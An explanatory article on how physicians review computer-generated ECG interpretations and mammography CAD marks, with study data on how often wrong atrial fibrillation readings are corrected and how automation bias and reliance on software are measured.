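# Physician overreading of computerized ECG interpretations and mammography CAD marks

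## How a computer reading becomes a signed medical report

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, usually from 12 leads, which are 12 views of the same heartbeats taken through electrodes on the chest and limbs. A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Hospitals have used software to analyse ECGs since the 1970s and mammograms since the late 1990s, but a physician must review the material and sign it before it becomes a medical report. For ECGs, this review is called overreading, and the physician confirms or edits the diagnosis printed by the software.

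NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), a New York hospital, put the US total for that year at about 100 million ECGs, so even a small share of wrong reports would affect many patients. Software and physicians divide the work differently for ECGs than for mammograms, so a finding about one test may not hold for the other.

### The ECG: measurements first, then rules

Pipberger and colleagues reported the first attempt to read ECGs by computer in 1960, according to the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Corabian (2002), in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, dates the first commercial programs to the early 1970s and their rapid spread to the late 1980s and 1990s. The 12SL program, one of the most widely used, appeared in 1980. From 1982 it ran in an ECG cart that printed a reading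 at the bedside in under ten seconds, according to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019). Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, a joint statement of US heart societies, judged that "many if not most" American ECGs came from machines with such software.

A standard resting ECG lasts ten seconds. Each normal heartbeat leaves a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. Kligfield and colleagues divide what the software does with this signal into five steps:

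1. It converts the signal to digital form and filters out noise, such as the slow drift that breathing causes.
2. It finds the heartbeats, separates the dominant shape from stray beats, and builds one average or median beat for each lead.
3. It locates the start and end of each wave.
4. It measures the heights of the waves and the intervals between them.
5. It assigns a diagnosis to those measurements, by fixed rules or by statistics.

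In 2002, according to Corabian, fixed rules arranged as a decision tree were the most common approach. A rule for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, probably looks for uneven spacing between beats and no clear P waves. People outside the manufacturers can't be certain. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish primary-care study, reports no known publication that describes the algorithm in detail.

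Each step works on the output of the one before, so an early error carries through to later steps. Extra beats make the spacing uneven even when the underlying rhythm is normal, and electrical noise can hide the P waves. In the Swedish study, extra beats appeared in about half of the misread tracings, and major artefacts accounted for another tenth of the errors. Results also vary between manufacturers' programs. Kligfield and colleagues cite tests in which different systems' measurements of the same reference ECGs differed enough to change the diagnosis.

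The fifth step produces the computer statement, a draft diagnosis that the software prints on the tracing before any physician has read it, such as "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "anterior infarct" (damage to the front wall of the heart). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared GE Healthcare's 12SL software to give an initial interpretation that the physician may then confirm, edit or delete, and GE Healthcare adds a hazard warning that a qualified physician must review every analysis. AliveCor's *Kardia 12L System IFU*, the instructions for a newer ECG device, also states that the physician may confirm, edit or delete the interpretation, and it tells users not to act on the automated result until a qualified physician has reviewed it.

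The *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing* guide from Niagara Health, an Ontario hospital system, shows that the interpretation box on the physician's screen opens with the machine's text in it, along with the emergency physician's preliminary reading if there is one. The signature line normally reads "Unconfirmed Report" until someone acts on the report. The reading physician makes any needed changes and signs. If the physician signs without changing anything, the software's wording becomes the final report. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, made every correction by typing free text.

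### Two physicians, two kinds of knowledge

Two physicians often handle the same computer-read ECG. The ordering physician, in an emergency department or clinic, is with the patient and knows the symptoms, history and drugs. This physician gets the tracing, with the computer statement on it, within seconds and may have to act on it immediately. The overreading physician, usually a cardiologist, signs the final report later, often after working through a long queue, and often sees only the tracing, the patient's age and sex, and perhaps an earlier ECG.

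Hospitals tend to have a few physicians do most of the overreading. Of the 104 physicians who had finalized tracings in Chiu and colleagues' sample, half had handled 177 or fewer. Eight had read so many that the researchers drew only 10,000 tracings from each, to keep these physicians from dominating the data. NewYork-Presbyterian reported that by 2005, an attending cardiologist had checked every computer-read ECG at its Weill Cornell center for more than 25 years.

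The separation matters because an ECG pattern does not settle what is wrong with a patient. Corabian notes that the same pattern can appear in people with different conditions, so a reading should take account of age, sex, complaint and other tests. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks in which the first emergency-department ECG was normal in 30,759, or about 8%. A cardiologist could correctly confirm "normal ECG" for any of those patients and leave the heart attack undetected, and only the ordering physician would be in a position to catch it. But an ordering physician with little ECG training may know the patient well and still be unable to tell that the printed rhythm is wrong.

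### The mammogram: the radiologist first, then the marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a radiologist to judge. The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. CAD spread through US practices over the following decade, helped by extra payment for its use.

FDA (1998) described the intended routine in a notice issued three days after the approval. The ImageChecker scanned the film with a laser and processed the digital signal for possible signs of cancer. Meanwhile, the radiologist read the mammogram in the ordinary way, without seeing the marks. The radiologist switched on the display only after this reading, then rechecked the highlighted areas on the original film for anything missed that needed further tests. For each mark, the radiologist either accepted that the spot deserved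 follow-up or dismissed it.

The radiologist then grades the examination on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is, decides whether to call the woman back, and signs the report. In most US practices one radiologist does this alone. Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram.

The case for CAD marks rested on why radiologists were thought to miss cancers. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers routine screening found, another 20 went undetected until later. In about half of those 20, the radiologist had overlooked visible signs, and in the other half the signs were there but looked benign. A mark can plausibly help with an oversight by sending the radiologist back to a place that got too little attention, but it is much less clear why it should help with a spot the radiologist has already examined and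 judged harmless.

### A diagnosis to accept, or a place to look again

US law distinguishes marking an image from diagnosing it. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) defines a CAD device as one that directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The device is not meant to replace the radiologist's review or "to recommend diagnosis". Separate rules cover software that assesses whether a lesion looks like cancer and software that sorts a worklist by urgency.

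A computerized ECG interpretation gives the physician a complete diagnosis in words to agree or disagree with. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the ImageChecker, a mammography CAD mark only identifies an area that "may warrant a second review". The radiologist still has to decide what the spot is.

Computerized ECG interpretations and mammography marks also differ in what happens when the physician does nothing. If a cardiologist signs an ECG without correcting the computer's interpretation, any errors in it enter the patient's record under the cardiologist's name. A wrong mark on a mammogram does harm only if the radiologist acts on it. The greater danger in mammography is a cancer the software leaves unmarked, because the radiologist may take the absence of marks as reassurance, which the software was never designed to give.

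### Measuring accuracy: 1,000 screened women

A handful of measures recur in research on both tests, and they are easiest to show with screening figures. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 458,175 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up the breast image in thin slices and is now the most common screening method in the United States. The averages below are the paper's counts scaled down to 1,000 examinations, with one woman per examination, so they include fractions.

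| Per 1,000 women | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist recalled her | 5.8 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Radiologist did not recall her | 0.8 | 915.8 | 916.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

- **Recall rate** is the share of all screened women whom the radiologist calls back for further tests: 83.4 of 1,000, or 8.3%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls: 5.8 of 6.6, or 87.4% on the unrounded counts.
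- **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall: 915.8 of 993.4, or 92.2%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 5.8 of 83.4, or 6.9%.

The 0.8 figure covers interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnosed within 12 months of a negative screen and before the next one. Some were visible on the mammogram and the radiologist missed them, but others may have been invisible or grown afterwards, and the count alone does not separate the two groups.

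Positive predictive value is much lower than the other percentages because cancer is rare among screened women, so about 13 women without cancer are recalled for each woman recalled who has it. If half the women had cancer, the same radiologist, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a positive predictive value of about 92%. This matters for laboratory studies of CAD, which commonly use sets of mammograms with a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees.

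Sensitivity alone can also mislead. A radiologist recalls a woman when their suspicion about her mammogram passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers and recalls more women who have none, without making the radiologist better at telling the two apart. Radiologists set different thresholds. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which cover US screening from 2011 to 2021, only 71.5% of radiologists reading tomosynthesis had a recall rate within the 5% to 12% range that experts consider acceptable.

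The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve deals with this by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The table above gives one point on such a curve, 87.4% sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 7.8%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If CAD leads radiologists to recall more women, their sensitivity can rise while their AUC stays the same. For that reason, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, recommends including a measure based on the ROC curve in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it.

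### Who reads first

The same software can help or mislead depending on when the physician sees its output. In sequential reading, the physician reads first and then sees the software's result, as in the routine the FDA described in 1998. In concurrent reading, the software's result is available to the physician throughout. In independent reading, the physician and the software each read without the other's result, and a rule or another reader then combines the two.

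The reading order also determines what researchers can measure. Sequential reading records the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the marks, so researchers can count the cases in which the marks changed the decision. Concurrent reading records only the final opinion. To learn what the radiologist would have decided without the software, researchers need an unaided session with the same cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases.

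Ordinary ECG overreading does not fit any of these orders exactly. The computer interprets the tracing first, and the physician then sees the tracing and the finished statement together, which is closest to concurrent reading. A hospital's files therefore show which statements its physicians changed, but not what those physicians would have diagnosed from the tracing alone.

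## How often physicians correct a wrong ECG reading

The modification rate is the share of all computer reports that the physician edits, whether or not the computer was wrong. A hospital can calculate it by comparing its computer statements with its signed reports. The correction rate is the share of wrong computer readings that the physician corrects. To measure it, someone, preferably a panel of experts, has to reread the ECGs and establish which computer statements were wrong.

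The two rates can diverge, as this invented example shows. Suppose a hospital's physicians sign 1,000 ECG reports a year for three years and reword 100 already correct statements each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong computer readings | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong readings the physicians corrected | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Right readings the physicians reworded | 100 | 100 | 100 |
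| Modification rate | 34% | 18% | 18% |
| Correction rate | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| Errors left in signed reports | 60 | 20 | 220 |

In year 2, the software is better than in year 1 and the physicians are just as careful. In year 3, the software is as bad as it was in year 1, and the physicians leave most of its errors uncorrected. The modification rate is 18% in both year 2 and year 3, so someone who had only that rate could not tell the two years apart.

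The best field evidence on correction rates concerns atrial fibrillation, where researchers can trace an error from the computer's printed reading to a prescription. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so physicians often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting and make bleeding more likely. A patient wrongly diagnosed with it takes on the bleeding risk without any benefit. Physicians also use anticoagulants for atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers beat very fast but regularly.

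### Knowing the patient and knowing the ECG

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 hospital ECGs that software had interpreted as atrial fibrillation. The software was wrong on 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%). The share of patients is higher than the share of tracings probably because people who really have atrial fibrillation get repeated ECGs, and each adds a correct reading to the total.

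The researchers then reviewed the medical records of the 382 patients. The physician who ordered the ECG had not corrected the false reading for 92 of them (24%), so the correction rate was 76%.

That figure combines all kinds of ordering physicians. Anh, Krishnan and Bogun (2006), in *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis*, re-examined the same ECGs and compared correction rates by type of reader. Cardiologists who had ordered the ECG for their own patient corrected 94% of the false readings, compared with 71% for other ordering physicians and 72% for cardiologists who were overreading and had no part in the patient's care.

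Knowledge of the patient is the most likely explanation for a 22-point gap between two groups of cardiologists, since a difference that large is hard to attribute to skill with ECGs. A cardiologist who is treating the patient can feel the pulse, compare old tracings, remember that the patient has always had extra beats, and order another ECG if the patient was shivering during the recording. An overreader usually has only one page to look at and more ECGs waiting.

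But a cardiologist about to prescribe an anticoagulant also has a strong reason to check the ECG carefully, while an overreader may assume that the treating physician already knows the rhythm. The ECGs were not randomly assigned to readers, so the cardiologists' own patients may have had tracings that were easier to read correctly, or rhythms that an earlier test had already identified.

The 72% suggests that specialist overreading is a limited safety net for the ordering physician, since specialists without the patient did about as well as non-specialists with the patient. Two readers can still catch more errors than one. If their misses were independent, only about 8% of the false readings would get past both (29% of 28%). The true figure is probably higher, because a tracing with faint P waves is likely to fool both. The overreader also tends to see the tracing after the ordering physician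 has acted.

Swedish evidence shows fairly clearly that knowing the patient isn't enough by itself. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers all 31 primary care centres in a region of about 200,000 people. In the first half of 2016, the centres recorded 15,799 ECGs, and the software printed atrial fibrillation or flutter for 988 patients. Two experienced readers reviewed all 988 tracings, and a heart rhythm specialist joined them for those that looked wrong.

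They judged 89 of the computer readings false. Readings of flutter were false much more often (27 of 80, or 34%) than readings of atrial fibrillation (62 of 908, or 7%).

The patients' notes contained the primary care physician's own reading in 77 of the 89 cases. The physician had accepted the false diagnosis in 36 of these and corrected it in 41, a correction rate of 53%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 42% to 64%.

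These physicians had the patient in the room, but for most of them reading ECGs was a small part of a very broad job. Some of the false readings were also hard to spot. In one, the P waves were small and clear in only one or two leads. The reasons for the visits were little help in judging the rhythm, since 49% of the patients with misread ECGs had come for a scheduled routine appointment and only 3% because of palpitations.

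In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist to look at the tracing, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. That rate overstates the benefit of consultation, because a physician who asks for help already has doubts. Excluding these cases also lowers the estimated correction rate for primary care physicians working alone. If all nine were among the 41 corrections, physicians working alone corrected 32 of 68 wrong readings, a little under half.

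Together, the two sets of results suggest that a reader needs both cardiology training and knowledge of the patient. The correction rate was 94% for readers with both, at most 72% for readers with only one, and closer to 50% in primary care. The results come from two countries and two software programs and span more than a decade, so the exact differences between the rates don't mean much, but their order is more believable.

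### Do physicians "often" fail?

Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams* that clinicians rely too much on automated ECG reports. They base this on 21 requests for advice that a specialist cardiology nurse reviewed over six months at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. In 19 of them, the software had reported atrial fibrillation that the patient did not have.

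This sample can't show how often physicians correct a false reading. A physician who noticed the error would have had no reason to send the request, so the sample leaves out every correction. The 19 also include no patient who really had atrial fibrillation, which is odd given how common the condition is, so the requests were probably not a full record of what the emergency department sent.

A proper estimate of how often physicians correct wrong readings has to count all the wrong readings, including those that physicians caught. Researchers have made such estimates in several places, with quite different results.

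| Study | Who was reading | Wrong readings counted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anh and colleagues | Cardiologists, own patients | False atrial fibrillation | 94% |
| Bae and colleagues | Ordering physicians, Korean hospital | 217 ECGs, false and missed atrial fibrillation | 92% |
| Bogun and colleagues | All ordering physicians, hospital | 382 patients with false atrial fibrillation | 76% |
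| Anh and colleagues | Overreading cardiologists | False atrial fibrillation | 72% |
| Anh and colleagues | Other ordering physicians | False atrial fibrillation | 71% |
| Deep neural network study | Physicians overreading | About 99 ECGs, false and missed atrial fibrillation | 62% |
| Swedish primary care study | Primary care physicians | 77 patients with false atrial fibrillation or flutter | 53% |

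*Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes a Korean study in which two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs that software had already interpreted. The software had reported atrial fibrillation on 98 tracings that showed something else and missed it on 119 that did show it. Of those 217 errors, 17 (7.8%) had not been corrected.

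Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the ordering physician fixed it or if the software got the rhythm right on a repeat ECG. The 92% therefore includes some corrections made by the software rather than the physician.

The Swedish researchers, citing the same Korean study, put its correction rate at 85%. They were most likely counting only the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. If all 17 uncorrected errors were of that kind, the rate would be 83% (81 of 98), close to their figure. The correction rate for the same hospital's physicians can therefore be 92% or 85%, depending on whether the denominator includes the missed cases.

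The Korean study also covers atrial fibrillation that the software wrongly labelled "sinus rhythm". The American and Swedish studies could not detect these misses because they included only ECGs on which the software had printed atrial fibrillation. In Korea, the misses outnumbered the false alarms. A physician who accepts one leaves the patient without treatment that might prevent a stroke, and a printed "sinus rhythm" gives the physician no particular reason to look again.

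The 62% comes from *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019), which mainly compared a newer program, Cardiologs, with an older one, Veritas, whose statements physicians were overreading in ordinary practice. The researchers had experts read 500 ECGs that at least one of the programs had labelled atrial fibrillation.

Veritas misread about 99 of the 500 tracings, and the physicians' final reading was right on only 62% of those (confidence interval 52% to 71%). The sample is weighted towards difficult tracings, since some were included because the programs disagreed on them. Physicians still raised accuracy across all 500 from 80% to 90%, though they may also have changed some correct readings to wrong ones.

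Whether physicians "often" fail to correct wrong readings depends on the denominator. In the Swedish study, physicians accepted 36 false readings, equal to 47% of the wrong readings with a recorded opinion, 3.6% of the 988 patients given the diagnosis by the software, and about 0.3% of the 13,011 patients who had an ECG. In the Korean study, physicians left 17 errors uncorrected, equal to 7.8% of the errors and less than 0.2% of the tracings.

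All of these figures are correct. The percentage of all tracings is useful for judging the total harm the arrangement does, but it is a poor measure of the physicians, because the software is usually right and leaves them nothing to catch. Wrong statements are the right denominator for measuring how well physicians guard against them. By that measure, physicians fail to correct 6% to 47% of wrong statements. "Often" fairly describes how frequently this happens in primary care, but not among cardiologists treating their own patients.

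### What happened to the patients

In Bogun and colleagues' hospital sample, 39 patients began inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation.

These figures are 10%, 24% and 11% of the 382 patients whose ECG the software misread. Physicians caught the error in most of these patients, so the percentages understate how often an uncorrected misreading had consequences. Among the 92 patients whose ordering physician accepted the misreading, 42% got unnecessary treatment and 98% got unnecessary tests.

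In Sweden, 12 of the 36 patients whose physician had accepted the false diagnosis started anticoagulants because of it. One patient received a beta-blocker and another received digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Physicians sent 10 patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm, usually with an electric shock. Others had a heart ultrasound or wore a portable recorder.

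The Swedish records show no major bleeding among the 12 patients on anticoagulants, and Bae and colleagues also report no serious consequences, but samples this small can't rule out a small harm. The Swedish researchers put the rate of major bleeding on these drugs at 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients a year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a full year would have about 0.35 to 0.5 major bleeds in total, so the most likely number is zero, even if every prescription was a mistake.

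*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research up to 2002, also found that wrong ECG readings seldom led to bad outcomes for patients. It reported considerable disagreement among cardiologists, which matters wherever a panel of cardiologists decides what counts as an error.

A false diagnosis can also stay in the record after the visit. A false label of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation is especially hard to correct, because a later physician who finds a normal rhythm can reasonably conclude that the patient is between episodes. In Sweden, five of the 12 patients on anticoagulants did later get a correct diagnosis, at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service.

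Every Swedish patient who starts an anticoagulant goes through such a service. The researchers suggest having physicians skilled at reading ECGs check the tracing there before treatment continues. This is a sensible place for a second look because it concentrates expert time on the tracings where an error is about to affect treatment. It would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the software missed.

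### Why fewer edits need not mean fewer errors

In the largest data set on physicians' changes to ECG reports, from Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues compared the software's text with the signed text for 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. The two differed in 31.3% of cases. Every difference counted equally, from tidying the wording to removing a heart attack diagnosis.

Many of the changes were clearly substantive. Physicians removed 44.6% of the software's "anterior infarct" readings and 32.0% of its readings of "inferior infarct", which is damage to the lower wall of the heart. The finding they added most often was a prolonged QT interval, in 2,565 reports. It means that the lower chambers take too long to recover after each beat, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. Physicians also noted a pacemaker in 1,826 reports where the software had not listed one.

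The study had no independent reading of the same tracings, so its 31.3% modification rate can't be used to calculate how often physicians corrected wrong readings. An infarct diagnosis that a physician deleted may have been right or wrong. More important, the 109,741 reports that nobody changed contain correct statements and missed errors in unknown proportions.

It isn't a clean measure of the software's error rate either. How often the software is "wrong" depends heavily on what the researchers count:

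- NewYork-Presbyterian reported in 2005 that 7.8% of the software's rhythm statements needed revision, leaving out patients with pacemakers.
- Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, had two experts reread 2,112 randomly chosen ECGs and found the rhythm wrong in 12%. The software was right on 95% of normal sinus rhythms and on only 53.5% of the others.
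- Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, counted every kind of finding in 526 patients with heart complaints, and put the share of wrong readings at about 39%. Two cardiologists checked the tracings without seeing the software's answers.
- *Errors of Computer Electrocardiography* (1997) describes one cardiologist's review of 6,938 computer readings, in which he or she changed 48.4%.

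How often physicians correct a wrong reading depends on the patients as much as on the definitions used. In the sample that Shah and Rubin used, abnormal rhythms made up 17% of the tracings and about two thirds of the errors. Physicians on a cardiac ward will therefore have far more wrong statements to catch than those in a clinic doing routine checks. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* notes that the reported frequency of wrong automated diagnoses in Japan also varies with the type of institution.

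At Cedars-Sinai the modification rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, since physicians made fewer edits to readings from newer versions. But the rate would also have fallen if physicians had become more willing to sign whatever the software printed. Years 2 and 3 of the invented figures above illustrate these two explanations.

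The rate rose from 30.9% in 2013–14 to 47.6% in 2015–16, then fell to 39.4% in 2017–18 and 21.7% in 2019–20. Steadily improving software would not easily explain the rise in 2015–16.

The paper's yearly counts of ECGs read by each program version allow a rough check. Version 22 read 8,489 of the 9,600 tracings from 2015–16, and physicians edited about 4,567 of the 9,600 reports. Even if they edited every report from the other versions, they must also have edited at least 3,456 of version 22's reports, or 41%.

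In 2019–20 physicians edited about 2,601 reports in total, and version 22 had read 7,784 tracings. Even if every edit had been to one of version 22's reports, the edit rate for that version would be 33%. The rate for the same version therefore fell by at least 7 percentage points, and a newer program can't account for that part of the fall.

Growing deference to the computer could explain the decline, but so could a change in which physicians were signing reports. Eight physicians accounted for half of the tracings in the sample, and the researchers could not adjust for physicians joining or leaving. If one of the eight habitually rewrote reports and retired around 2018, the rate would drop even if no one else changed their habits. The researchers also excluded physicians who altered more than 95% of their reports, so individual habits at this hospital evidently varied a great deal.

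A fairly cheap study could distinguish between these explanations. Experts would take a random sample of unedited reports from an early year and a late one, reread the ECGs without seeing the computer statements, and count the errors in each year's reports. Errors should have become more common if deference caused the fall, and rarer or at least no more common if better software did.

Chiu and colleagues write that physicians with more years in practice edited a larger share of reports, but the figures they give from Cedars-Sinai don't rise steadily. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience edited 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years edited 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years edited 28.4%.

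The researchers suggested that senior physicians may have edited more often because they scrutinized the readings more closely or were more confident in overruling the software. That may be right, but leaving a correct statement alone is also good overreading. Without knowing which statements were wrong, we can't tell whether the group that edited 41.5% caught more errors than the group that edited 24.7% or just rewrote more sentences.

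## How a wrong computer reading changes what the physician sees and does

A correction rate does not explain why physicians left an error in place. The Swedish primary care physicians who accepted a false reading may have trusted the printout over what they could see in the tracing. They may have misread the tracing themselves, in which case they would have made the same mistake without the printout. Or they may have known that the software, which was right about nine times in ten, read ECGs better than they did, and sensibly deferred to it.

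The remedy depends on why the physician accepted the wrong reading. Physicians who misread tracings need training, and those who sensibly defer to the computer need better software. Those who can read the tracing but follow the computer's reading anyway may need to see it later or in another form.

### Bias, ignorance and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition, in which people treat the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person accepts a false output, such as a reading of atrial fibrillation on a normal tracing, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag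 it. Some people in earlier experiments made errors of commission after looking at all the information they needed, which researchers call "looking but not seeing", so carelessness does not fully explain these errors.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment shows why studies need a comparison without the machine. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, and each list of drugs included one dangerous order. In three cases the warning software worked properly, in three it missed the dangerous order and warned against a safe drug, and in three the students had no software.

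Students missed the dangerous order 78% of the time with the faulty software and 49% of the time with no software, so the faulty software explains only 29 of the 78 percentage points. The false warnings had a much clearer effect. Students left out the safe drug 64% of the time after a false warning, compared with 7% of the time without software. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and had given them a drug reference for checking.

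Reasonable trust is hard to separate from bias, because a person who defers sensibly will also accept wrong answers. Suppose software prints "atrial fibrillation" on 1,000 tracings and is right on 910 of them, close to the rate in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. Suppose also that a physician reading alone would be right 80% of the time (an invented figure), whether or not the software was right. The two would disagree on 254 tracings, with the software right on 182 and the physician right on 72.

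| How the physician settles disagreements | Tracings read correctly | False computer readings corrected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own reading | 800 | 72 |
| Always follows the software | 910 | 0 |
| Follows the software in 72% of disagreements, chosen at random | 879 | 20 |
| Follows the software only when it is right | 982 | 72 |

The physician who always follows the software corrects none of its errors and still makes 110 fewer mistakes than the one who ignores it. For a physician who can't tell a correct printout from a wrong one, always following the software is the most accurate policy, though to an observer a correction rate of zero would look like extreme automation bias. It may not be the safest policy, since giving an unneeded anticoagulant and leaving a stroke risk untreated do different amounts of harm.

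Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a formal measure. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here *a* is the final choice, y^AI is the machine's recommendation, and y^H is the judgment the person made alone. Cases in which y^AI and y^H agree don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the machine or their own judgment. A person over-relies on the machine if their γ is higher than that of someone who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

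Guo and colleagues split the person's shortfall from that ideal into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the software too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In the table, the physician who follows the software in a random 72% of disagreements has the ideal reliance level, since the software is right in 72% of them, so the whole shortfall of 103 readings is discrimination loss. Telling this physician to trust the software less would make the readings less accurate.

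Researchers can calculate either loss only from experiments, because ordinary ECG files lack the physician's unaided reading.

Physicians can also trust the software too little. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the ECGs of 180 patients whose diagnoses the researchers knew from evidence other than the ECG. The program was right 76% of the time, while the readers were right 54% of the time alone and 62% after seeing the program's report.

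### The same tracings with and without the printout

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care physicians around Minneapolis and St. Paul ten case descriptions based on real visits, each with an ECG. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also got the computer report.

Physicians given the computer reports agreed with the original clinical diagnosis more often than those without them. The gain was largest for two cases with uncommon diagnoses that the reports mentioned, which is where a reminder should help most. Physicians with reports also spent 15 seconds less on each tracing, about 45 seconds instead of 60. But their diagnoses tended to match the reports even when the reports were wrong. Both groups read the same tracings, so the difference can't be due to difficult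 ECGs.

*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) measured the effects of right and wrong computer advice separately. In this randomized crossover trial, 30 residents (physicians in specialist training) read 23 ECGs. Each resident read some with the computer's interpretation and some without it, so the researchers could compare the same resident's performance under both conditions.

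| | Without the computer's reading | With the computer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the computer's wrong reading | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Correct advice raised accuracy by 15 points. Wrong advice lowered it by 8.4 points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 13% of such trials (p = 0.131). Agreement with the wrong readings nearly doubled, a change much too large to attribute to chance.

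Residents adopted many of the computer's wrong readings but lost little accuracy, partly because they were already making many mistakes. When a resident who would have misread a tracing anyway makes the computer's mistake instead, agreement with the computer rises but accuracy does not fall.

The two measures also count different things. With wrong advice, 67.7% agreement and 48.3% accuracy add up to 116%, so they can't be shares of the same answers. An ECG often has several findings, and the researchers scored accuracy on the findings cardiologists had identified. A resident who copied a false "anterior infarct" from the printout but correctly noted a slow rhythm would have agreed with the computer's error and still scored for the rhythm.

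Residents who never saw the computer's wrong reading made the same mistake 34.6% of the time, so only about half of the 67.7% agreement came from the printout. Someone who had only the residents' final answers would have blamed the computer for roughly twice as many errors as it caused. The uncorrected errors that field studies find in hospital and clinic records probably also include some that physicians would have made without the computer, although the proportion will depend on the readers and the tracings.

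These figures also give a rough break-even point. If correct advice adds 15 points and wrong advice subtracts 8.4, the printout raises average accuracy as long as the computer is right more than about 36% of the time. ECG software is right more often than that, even on abnormal rhythms. However, the calculation treats every finding as equally important, and missing a heart attack is more serious than many other errors.

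Other experiments also found a net benefit. In Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs, in matched pairs with and without the computer's interpretation. With it, they read 28% faster and came closer to an expert benchmark, without more false positives. They benefited most on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses, where they probably had the least need to question the printout.

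In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues tested 892 people, from nurses to cardiology trainees. With the computer report, accuracy rose by 15.1 points and reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Everyone read the 30 tracings first without the report and then with it, so familiarity may explain part of the gain in accuracy and probably explains much of the time saved.

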